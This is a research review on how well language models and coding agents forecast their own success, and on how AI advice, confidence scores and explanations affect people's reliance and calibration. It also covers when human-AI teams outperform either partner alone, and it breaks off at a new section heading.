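Barkan and colleagues tested language models' forecasts of their own success in three experiments. In the first, models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before trying them. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. More capable models were generally no better at this, although Anthropic's Claude models did improve from one to the next.

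In the second experiment, a model received nine offers of work, one after another, and could accept or decline each. It earned $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure, so bad forecasts could reduce its earnings. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every offer would therefore break even on average, while one that predicted its results perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

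After each job it accepted, the model learned whether it had succeeded, and some models used this information much better than others. Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon declined about half the offers and made a growing profit. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. All the models kept predicting success more than half the time, even though they had failed about half the time so far.

The models' choices were approximately rational given their own estimates of success, so the poor decisions came from inaccurate estimates. The models that improved did so mainly by accepting less work, while their ability to tell jobs they would complete from jobs they would fail hardly changed. Being more selective still raised their earnings because they already had some of that ability. With an AUROC of 0.5, declining more offers would have removed successes and failures in equal proportion and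 earned nothing extra.

#### During and after the work

In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. They could make up to 70 tool calls per problem and estimated their chance of success after every call. Barkan and colleagues expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each problem.

Only four of the ten models were significantly better at distinguishing their successes from their failures after finishing a task than after the first step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Models with step-by-step reasoning did no better than those without.

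The Sonnet models' discrimination first rose, then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on problems they would solve, but it also rose gradually on those they would fail, until it was similar for both groups. A developer relying on such an agent's estimates might therefore learn more from an early estimate than from one made just before the agent submits its work. Several Sonnet models' discrimination improved again when they were asked to reflect on their submitted work.

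Kaddour and colleagues also found that agents that estimated the chance of success before any work began were better calibrated, and better at separating successes from failures, than agents that examined the finished code in the ordinary way. The finished code may look plausible even when it is wrong, because an agent that has misunderstood a problem can still write tidy code that does what the agent thought it should do. Kaddour and colleagues concluded that a preference for the model's own work did not explain the overconfidence. Telling the assessor to look for bugs gave the best calibration of the methods they tried, so a developer who wants a second opinion should probably ask what is wrong with the code rather than whether it works.

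The models in both studies are now old, and some of the newest agents rarely fail at this kind of task. Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* lists a score of 99.4% for Claude Opus 5 on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a test of long software tasks. An agent with that score would look almost perfectly calibrated if it predicted success with 95% confidence every time. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real paid remote work, the best score is about 21%, so the same predictions would be about 74 points too high. Good calibration on coding tests may therefore show only that an agent rarely fails them.

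Even a skilled agent can fail at a task because it lacks information. HiL-Bench tests whether agents notice such gaps and ask suitable questions. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores about 80 and GPT-6 Astra about 65. These models appear to do much better than the earlier ones that hardly ever asked when they needed to, although the tests are too different for a direct comparison.

#### Teaching an agent to forecast

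Training on whole tasks can improve an agent's forecasts of its own success. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had an agent attempt each task several times and state its confidence at every step. The training reward compared each stated confidence with whether the attempt eventually succeeded. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, this training cut the expected calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing the success rate. It also improved results when the agent could choose which tasks to carry out.

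Hathidara then separated two abilities that a single AUROC figure can combine. The trained agent could recognize from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail. It was much less able to tell a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task, although it showed some early signs of this ability in TextWorld, a set of text-based games.

The first ability helps a developer decide which jobs to give the agent. If the agent correctly reports that it often fails at database changes, the developer can make those changes personally or check them all. But the developer needs the second ability when an agent that usually gets such changes right leaves out a column and still reports that all 10 tasks are complete.

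## What happens to people's judgement of their own knowledge when AI advises them?

A developer who reviews an agent's database change also has to judge how well they understand databases. People are imperfect at this even without AI. In 1977, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff showed people children's drawings and asked whether each was from Europe or Asia. People were right 53% of the time, close to chance, but their average confidence was 68%. The gap shrinks on easier questions, and people who get more than about 80% right tend to be slightly underconfident. Michael and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models.

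### Fewer people say "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person received six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that few texts mention so that a language model would probably make up an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

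In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, while those who could consult the model declined 6%. The model had failed to reply to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers. This time the share of questions declined fell from 44% without AI to 3% with it.

The third experiment also asked people how confident they were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI or payment, their confidence averaged 29.6 and they got 28% of the questions right, so their average confidence closely matched their accuracy. With AI, their confidence averaged 75.9 but they got 10% right. Since accuracy fell, some people must have given up answers that they would otherwise have got right, rather than using the model only to fill gaps in their knowledge.

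The last three experiments also tested the effect of payment. Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the fourth and fifth experiments, they saw a reminder of this before every question. The fifth also showed the AI's advice automatically instead of on request.

| Experiment | Payment | Declined: without AI / with AI | Correct: without AI / with AI |
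|---|---|---|---|
| Third | No | 17% / 1% | 28% / 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% / 2% | 33% / 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% / 2% | 28% / 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% / 8% | 27% / 16% |
| Fifth | No | 35% / 1% | 27% / 7% |
| Fifth | Yes | 39% / 7% | 27% / 14% |

When people could choose whether to consult the AI, payment made them consult it less often. Payment also helped those with AI get more questions right, but they still rarely declined to answer. With these payoffs, answering is worthwhile only when the answer is more likely right than wrong. In the third experiment, paid participants with AI were wrong on about 81% of the questions, which works out to an average loss of 6.4 cents per question, compared with about 1.3 cents for those without AI. Both groups guessed too much, since anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

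Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in refusals cannot reflect sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. This doesn't quite follow, since participants had little way of knowing it was wrong. If an assistant has been right about three times in four on other questions, 76% confidence in its next answer is reasonable. The researchers also gave the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest question but often got the others right.

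The experiments therefore show how badly people can do when an AI system is wrong and gives no warning, but not how often access to AI leaves people worse off. Marcoccia and colleagues also leave open whether advice that was usually right would reduce how often people decline to answer by the same amount. It probably would, because participants couldn't tell from the advice whether it was usually right.

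### When some of the advice is right

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments that mixed good and bad AI advice. The 1,372 participants were given puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

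Participants could consult an AI assistant. For each puzzle, it gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, people without the assistant solved 46% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71% when its answer was right and 32% when its answer was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time.

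Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person deliberately hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it. Across their experiments, when people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they gave its answer 73% of the time. Shaw and Nave count all of these cases as surrender.

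That figure probably overstates the problem. The assistant's wrong answers were ones that people often reach by themselves, and people without AI got 54% of the puzzles wrong, so some of those who "surrendered" would have made the same mistake alone. Others may have checked the explanation and found it convincing. Still, having wrong advice available raised the error rate from 54% to 69%.

Access to the assistant also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Part of this increase was justified, because accuracy averaged over right and wrong advice rose from 46% to about 51%. But overconfidence still grew from roughly 20 percentage points to 26. In the third experiment, where people rated their confidence after every puzzle, they were about equally confident whether the assistant had been right or wrong.

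### Better scores, same overestimate

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, asked 246 people to attempt 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test with help from ChatGPT. On average, participants got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. An earlier, much larger group averaged 9.5 on the same problems without AI.

The AI did not necessarily make people overestimate themselves. The researchers ran a second study that included a group without AI, and told everyone that accurate self-estimates would earn extra money.

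| | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |
| With AI | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |

A fairly good AI assistant raised people's scores and their estimates of those scores by about the same amount, so they misjudged their performance about as much as they did without it. Their confidence was also about as poor a guide to which answers were right, with an AUROC of 0.61 without AI and 0.62 with it.

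The reasons for the error may differ, however. In the first study, participants thought that the AI would score nearly 18 on its own, but it averaged 13.7. In their written comments, 59% of them described relying on it heavily, often by copying in the question and taking the answer. If they believed that the AI would get 18 right, they could reasonably expect a similar score themselves. So at least part of their error came from overestimating the AI. People who reported a better technical understanding of AI overestimated their own scores slightly more.

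Showing people a summary of the AI's reasoning did not make their estimates of their own scores more accurate in *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026). The study gave 559 people ten problems, of which the AI got five right. Participants who saw only the AI's answers scored 6.2 and estimated that they had scored 7.9. Those who also saw the summary trusted the AI more, but scored 6.1 and estimated 8.1.

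A third group saw the full reasoning and did worst, scoring 5.5 but estimating their score at 7.9. The cause is unclear because this group also got its advice from a different model and had to press a button to see the final answer. In all three groups, people's estimates were almost unrelated to their actual scores. People who said they carefully monitored their own thinking when working with AI overestimated themselves more, so a questionnaire about such habits would be a poor way to find reliable reviewers.

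### Confidence can keep good advice out

People can also be too reluctant to take an AI's advice. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people up to 16 visual puzzles in which they had to find the missing panel of a pattern. Participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then an explanation. They could change their answer at each step.

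| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any advice | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The researchers had told participants that the AI was historically right about 76% of the time. If it did as well on these puzzles, people could have raised their accuracy by 39 points by accepting all its answers, but they gained only 13. People who started out more confident were less likely to switch to a conflicting answer from the AI, with each extra point on the confidence scale cutting the odds by about 42%.

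Cohen and colleagues' participants gave the AI too little weight, while people who answered the film questions gave it too much. One likely reason is that Cohen and colleagues' participants had already committed to an answer, whereas many people with a film question had no answer of their own. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people typically shift their answers only about a third of the way towards another person's advice. However, the tasks also differed, and 27 people is a small sample.

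The explanations made people more confident but no more accurate. That result may be specific to visual puzzles, because Cohen and colleagues found that explanations improved accuracy on verbal logic problems. People who saw explanations written by a language model got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answer. A description of a visual pattern may be harder to check than a verbal argument, which a reader can check line by line.

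*Knowing About Knowing*, an earlier study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), found that participants who overestimated their own performance tended to rely on the AI too little. Overconfidence can therefore lead a developer to reject an agent's correct warning if they were already too sure of their own view, or to accept a faulty change if their confidence came from the agent.

### When a person's confidence follows the AI's

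In a randomized experiment, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025, *As Confidence Aligns*) found that people's confidence in themselves moved towards an AI's stated confidence. The effect could persist after the AI had stopped taking part.

This matters because a second opinion is useful only if it adds information. Suppose an agent makes ten database changes, two of them faulty, and reports 90% confidence in each. Without the report, the developer would have felt unsure about three of the changes, including both faulty ones, and checking those three would have caught both mistakes. But if the report raises the developer's confidence to about 90% on all ten, they no longer know which changes to check.

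The developer's agreement would also seem to support the agent's claim but would add almost no evidence for it, as when the officers of the *Royal Majesty* agreed on the ship's position.

Copying the AI's confidence can still improve a person's calibration. For example, a developer's confidence in an agent might rise from 60% to 90% when the agent is right 90% of the time. Researchers who measure only calibration could therefore report an improvement even though the person has become less useful as a reviewer.

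### What helps?

One simple safeguard is to record the person's answer and confidence before the AI's advice appears. The advice can still change the person's mind, but the original judgement stays on record, and a large difference between it and the advice can show which cases need checking.

Answering first may also change how people use the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs that made it harder to accept an AI's answer automatically, one of which had people decide before they saw it. Together, the designs reduced overreliance more than simply showing an explanation did, but people liked them less. Such designs may also lead people to reject more good advice. Cohen and colleagues' participants answered first and then made too little use of the AI, but no comparison group saw its answer immediately. Answering first is probably most useful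 when the AI is often wrong.

Feedback and payment can help people tell good advice from bad. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. When they consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they rejected its advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for other participants. They also followed correct advice slightly more often (92% against 88%), so they had not just become more suspicious of all advice.

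But participants still followed the wrong advice more often than not, and the experiment could not separate the effect of payment from that of feedback. Payment alone had a fairly small effect in the film experiments, which suggests that much of the effect here came from the feedback. Li and colleagues also found that people's confidence followed the AI's less closely when they got immediate feedback on their decisions, though a developer may have to wait much longer for feedback.

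#### Training people's confidence

Researchers have also tried directly to make people's self-confidence better match their accuracy. *"Are You Really Sure?"* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared three methods: having people consider why they might be wrong, having them think of their confidence as a bet, and showing them how well their past confidence had matched their results. In a further experiment, people with better-calibrated confidence performed better with the AI and relied on it more rationally in some respects.

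This kind of training can backfire if it ignores whether a person overestimates or underestimates themselves. In a study by He and colleagues, some participants completed a tutorial that revealed that the AI could be wrong. The tutorial improved people's self-assessment, and those who had overestimated themselves then relied on the AI more appropriately. But it could make reliance worse among those who had underestimated themselves. A warning that the AI makes mistakes may be unhelpful to people who already tend to doubt themselves when they are right.

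*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback on people's metacognition with 704 participants. The feedback reduced how much thinking they handed over to an AI assistant but did not significantly change how accurately they predicted their own scores on a six-question final test. In every group, including the one that had worked without AI, people underestimated their scores by 0.5 to 0.9 questions on average. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether such feedback would help people who are overconfident.

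## Does telling people how sure the AI is improve their decisions?

If a coding agent reports only 60% confidence in a database change, the developer can check the change before accepting it. This helps only if the developer catches more mistakes without rejecting correct changes. Researchers call this goal appropriate reliance, which means accepting AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

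### Two scores for appropriate reliance

Counting how often people agree with an AI system doesn't measure this well. A developer who already thought a change was safe will agree with a system that calls it safe, even if they ignored the advice. In most studies, people therefore answer once before they see the advice and again afterwards. In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two scores based on cases where the person's first answer and the advice conflict and one of them is right:

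- Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's correct answer after getting it wrong themselves.
- Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own correct answer when the AI's answer is wrong.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, of which ten measured relative AI reliance and nine measured relative self-reliance. Neither score covers cases where the person and the AI both start out wrong, so neither can show whether the AI's agreement stopped people from correcting a mistake.

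Suppose a developer judges 100 code changes as safe or faulty and then sees an AI system's verdict on each. They agree on 70 changes and are both right about 60 of those. Of the 30 disagreements, the AI is right in 20 and the developer in 10. The table shows three ways the developer might respond.

| Developer's response | Switches when the AI is right | Keeps own answer when the AI is wrong | Right in the end |
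|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | 16 of 20 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 78 |
| Lower trust in general | 10 of 20 (50%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 75 |
| Doubt mainly where the AI is wrong | 16 of 20 (80%) | 7 of 10 (70%) | 83 |

A general warning that the AI makes mistakes might move the developer from the first row to the second. Relative self-reliance would rise by 30 points, but relative AI reliance would fall by 30. The developer would end up with fewer right answers because the AI is right in most of the disagreements. If the developer were right in most of them, the same warning would help.

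The two scores add up to 100% for anyone who switches equally often whether the AI is right or wrong. Only a higher total, such as the 150% in the last row, shows that the person can tell good advice from bad. If an experiment reports only a fall in overreliance, the participants may simply have trusted the AI less.

### What people think the model knows

A language model's internal probabilities contain some information about which of its answers are wrong, but readers may get little of it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much is lost. Each of 301 participants saw 40 questions, along with a model's answer and explanation but not its probabilities, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

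The table compares the models' internal confidence with people's confidence in the models' answers. "Ordinary" means the explanation a model writes by default, and "matched" means wording that fits the model's internal confidence.

| Measure and model | Model itself | People, ordinary | People, matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
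| Calibration error, GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| AUROC, GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| AUROC, PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| AUROC, GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

People given ordinary explanations generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities distinguished the two fairly well.

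The choice of questions probably explains part of the overestimate. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions from across the whole range of model confidence, which made the set unusually hard. GPT-4o correctly answered 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions but only 63% of the questions in the experiment. Someone who expected 85% accuracy would therefore have been 22 points too high in the experiment. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling which answers were wrong.

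#### Longer answers and matched wording

In a second experiment, the models opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and wrote a long explanation, a short one or none. People responded strongly to the wording, but they also thought a model was more likely to be right the more it wrote. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). A coding agent's long account of its work may therefore reassure a developer without giving them a better reason to accept the work.

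Each person in this experiment saw a mixture of answers, some worded to match the model's confidence and some not. Steyvers and colleagues afterwards kept only the ratings where the two matched, so they didn't test how people respond when the wording always matches. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept ratings of "I am not sure" answers only when the model's probability was 65% or less. They also chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data, which makes the matched figures in the table somewhat flattering. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, GPT-3.5's calibration error was 0.20 and its AUROC was 0.65, both still better than with ordinary explanations.

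People who answered the exam questions themselves did not get more right when the wording matched the model's confidence. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. The wording could help them recognize a doubtful answer, but most didn't know enough to find a better one.

### Numbers, words and highlighted passages

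In an earlier study, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) showed people a confidence score with each of an AI system's recommendations. People followed high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, so their trust was better calibrated. But the scores did not improve their decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI.

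Rechkemmer and Yin found in 2022 that a system's stated confidence affected whether people believed it, but the accuracy people saw had a stronger effect on whether they followed it. This is sensible, since a system can state 95% confidence and still often be wrong. A new system with well-calibrated confidence scores may therefore need a track record before people act on those scores.

#### A percentage beside the verdict

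In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people use an AI fact-checker. For each of eight claims, the system gave a verdict and a certainty percentage, and people chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. They used the verdict 63% of the time when the certainty was above 50% and 47% of the time when it was below.

Reacting to the percentage couldn't improve people's decisions on average, because the researchers had balanced the claims so that the system was wrong as often when it was certain as when it was uncertain. The experiment shows that people react to a percentage even when it is unrelated to the system's accuracy.

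The percentage could also mislead. The system judged the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build to be "false", with 31% certainty. Someone who took this as the chance that the verdict was right would conclude that the claim was probably true. But the researchers had calculated the figure from how evenly the model's probability was spread over the possible verdicts, which is a different quantity.

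#### "I'm not sure, but..."

Words express uncertainty less precisely than percentages, and small differences in phrasing can change their effect. In 2024, Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when the answers began with "I'm not sure, but...". An impersonal expression of uncertainty had less effect.

The puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues suggests that which answers an AI doubts matters more than how it words the doubt. Doubt that was well targeted at wrong placements worked much better than doubt based on GPT-4.1's own belief, although both used the same words and people thought the AI sounded about equally unsure. In this part of the study, the model's belief had an AUROC of 0.5, which means it was no better than chance at separating wrong placements from correct ones.

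#### Which part is doubtful?

A single confidence figure for a long answer doesn't show the reader which part might be wrong. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared several ways of showing this in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could search the web or follow links before deciding whether to accept each answer.

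| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67% | 66% |
| One score for the whole answer | 66% | 62% |
| A score for each step of the reasoning | 67% | 65% |
| Doubtful words highlighted | 73% | 65% |

None of the uncertainty displays significantly changed accuracy. Highlighting doubtful words made people agree with the AI more. People who saw scores for the reasoning steps checked less for themselves, clicking links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty information.

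One explanation for the highlighting result is that people assumed the words without highlights were reliable. *SpanUQ* (2026), a paper on scoring uncertainty within an answer, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unmarked text. The highlights were also based on word probabilities, which depend on phrasing as well as truth. But each display used a different method to estimate uncertainty, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the display from the quality of the estimates.

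Highlighting worked much better in a small study, *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026). Twelve people read AI answers about fictional companies and took a quiz on the facts. Some of the answers contained planted errors. An AI check had compared each sentence with the source documents and highlighted the suspicious ones, and participants could open those documents with one click.

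| Display | Quiz accuracy |
|---|---|
| No highlighting | 78% |
| One colour for all suspicious sentences | 84% |
| Different colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 88% |
| Different colours and written explanations | 87% |

All three kinds of highlighting were clearly better than no highlighting, but the differences among them could be due to chance. Participants ranked the displays with more information as more useful, even though adding explanations brought no measurable gain.

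The highlights were also unusually accurate. By the researchers' own labels, the AI check marked all 104 faulty sentences and only 19 of the 501 sound ones. In a further test, Kamei and colleagues reversed the markings on half of the answers. Quiz accuracy was 79% on those and 90% on the others. The two halves used different questions, which may explain some of the gap, but the result fits the puzzle experiment. Highlighting helps people when it is accurate, but errors in it may remove the benefit.

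### Are explanations better than confidence?

An explanation gives people something to examine, but it can also persuade them. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

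The explanations didn't make people more accurate. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. The effect seemed weaker with the persuasive explanation and weakest with the extremely persuasive one, perhaps because people found its exaggerated language unconvincing. Much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, so the explanations made people less selective. The extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down, even though the timer started only after the whole explanation had appeared.

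An older experiment by Schemmer and colleagues similarly found that explanations helped people accept correct advice but didn't help them reject wrong advice. A language model can usually write a plausible explanation for right and wrong answers alike, whereas a good confidence score is lower for wrong ones.

Some direct evidence favors showing confidence over explanations. In a 2024 experiment with similar prediction tasks, Marusich and colleagues found that people made better decisions when they saw the uncertainty of a machine-learning system's predictions than when they saw the predictions alone. A 2021 experiment by an overlapping group found no such gain from explanations. The 2024 result is one of the clearer successes for showing uncertainty, although the system was a conventional classifier, not a language model that can generate arguments for its answer.

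Explanations did less harm in the fact-checking experiment. Warren and colleagues gave some participants reasons for the AI's verdict and others reasons for its certainty. Neither group used the AI's verdicts significantly more or less often than people who saw no explanation, whether the verdicts were right or wrong. Being able to open the evidence on the same screen probably protected them. Nearly two-thirds of participants opened both evidence documents for every claim. In earlier studies that offered links to outside sources, people followed the links only 10–28% of the time.

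But explanations made people look at the evidence less. Without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. A summary saves the reader time if it is faithful, but a faulty one could leave out the sentence that would have exposed the mistake, so the source should be easy to open.

### Making people think first

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, is to make people think before they can accept an AI's advice, for example by having them answer first. The designs of Buçinca and colleagues take this approach. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the methods that have improved appropriate reliance, and showing the AI's uncertainty among those that have had no effect.

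The main drawback is the effort required. If a developer takes five minutes to judge a code change unaided, judging 100 changes would take more than eight hours, which may defeat the purpose of using an agent. People are more willing to make the effort when a mistake would be serious. Raees and Papangelis describe research in which people were less likely to accept bad AI advice about an email to their boss than about the mood of a tweet.

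Quicker measures can sometimes help. Bo, Wan and Anderson tested several on users of language models in 2025 and found that a disclaimer that stayed on the screen tended to improve appropriate reliance. Other measures reduced overreliance but could slow decisions. A developer could also use the slow method only for changes the agent marks as doubtful, as long as the agent marks the right ones.

### When does a signal of doubt help?

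How much time this saves depends on how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and withholds the answers it is least sure of until only 5% of the rest are wrong. The model has to withhold 52% of its correct answers at an AUROC of 0.71, which is typical of published methods, and about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85.

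A developer could check those answers instead of losing them. With the weaker signal, they would check about 62 of every 100 changes and miss two of the 25 faulty ones. At five minutes per change, this would take about five hours, compared with about eight to check all 100. With the stronger signal, they would check 43 changes in about three and a half hours and miss three faulty ones.

The mistakes that warnings miss may be the most convincing ones. Repeated sampling, for example, gives no warning when a model makes the same false claim every time. Si and colleagues found that language models helped people check claims, but made their checking worse when the models were convincingly wrong. A developer therefore can't take the absence of a warning as proof that a change is sound.

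People also have to notice and understand the signal. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* never noticed the letters on a small screen that marked the ship's position as an estimate. In the fact-checking experiment, people said they had used the AI's certainty in 31% of their decisions and the evidence in 68%. A coding agent that writes "I have not checked whether this column exists" gives the developer a clearer idea of what to do than one that reports 60% confidence in the whole job.

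Even a clear and accurate warning helps little if the person has no better option. The people who answered exam questions with GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 mostly had to guess when they doubted the model, while the people who read about fictional companies could open the documents. A developer who knows little about databases can still use the agent's warning if they can run a test or ask a colleague.

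## When can a person and an AI system together beat the better of the two?

Complementarity requires a team to beat both of its members, which is a stricter standard than improving on the person alone. A developer who checks an agent's doubtful changes may do better than a developer working alone, but the agent alone might have done better still. If the law requires a doctor to make the final decision, it is enough to know whether the AI helps the doctor. But where either partner could do the job alone, a team that does worse than its better member is usually a poor choice.

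### What happens on average

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23.

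The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which the analysis includes, produced both outcomes with equally accurate AI systems:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
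|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues found that in more than 95% of the systems they analysed, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

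The type of task also mattered. Combinations performed 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better partner when choosing among fixed options, and 0.19 better when creating something, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 of the 370 results. One possible reason is that creative work is easier to divide. A person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI, whereas in most of the decision experiments both partners judged the whole case.

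Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. That might have been an early sign of progress, but later evidence doesn't continue the trend. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) synthesizes research on generative AI only, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the data. Across 420 papers, human-AI combinations beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell short of the better partner by 0.35. Leaving out the most unusual experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

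Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the new synthesis also tested the AI alone, so most research on working with generative AI cannot show whether the person added anything. Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the job. This fits the explanation for creative tasks. However, they compared many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons, so the finding is promising but tentative.

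People in most of the older experiments also had little chance to learn when the AI was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which people learned the correct answers during the task. When people got both this feedback and explanations from the AI, the combination tended to beat the better partner by 0.30 standard deviations, but it fell short by 0.31 when they got explanations without feedback. The positive estimate comes from 24 results, the true effect could still be zero, and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally. Still, people plausibly need feedback, since without it they can't find out which of the AI's explanations accompany wrong answers.

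### How two opinions combine

Suppose a developer and an AI system each judge whether a code change is safe or faulty, and both are equally likely beforehand. The developer is 70% sure that it is safe, and the AI is 80% sure that it is faulty. If both are well calibrated and their evidence is independent, Bayes' rule gives the answer:

1. The AI's 80% means odds of 80 to 20, or 4 to 1, that the change is faulty.
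2. The developer's 70% for "safe" leaves 30% for "faulty", which means odds of 3 to 7.
3. Multiplying the odds gives 12 to 7, so the change is faulty with a probability of 12/19, or about 63%.

The combined estimate still favors the AI's view, but the developer's evidence has made it much less certain. If the AI instead reports 95% when its evidence warrants only 80%, its odds become 19 to 1 and the combined probability is 89%, so the developer's evidence has little effect.

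An overconfident partner can also reverse the decision. If the developer is 90% sure that the change is safe and the AI has a warranted 80% confidence that it is faulty, the combined chance of a fault is 31%, so the pair should side with the developer. If the AI instead reports an inflated 95%, the combined chance appears to be 68%, and the pair sides with the AI.

Calibration makes the two partners' confidence comparable, but it doesn't guarantee any gain. Suppose each partner is right about 75% of all changes, and they go with whoever is more confident. The table shows how often the pair would be right in four cases.

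| How confidence varies | Accuracy together |
|---|---|
| Both are 75% sure of every change | 75% |
| Each is 90% sure of half and 60% sure of the rest, and they find the same changes easy | 75% |
| The same, but what one finds easy is unrelated to what the other finds easy | 82.5% |
| The same, but each is sure exactly where the other is not | 90% |

To gain, the partners need discrimination as well as calibration, and they also need to be unsure about different changes.

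### When pairs of people share their confidence

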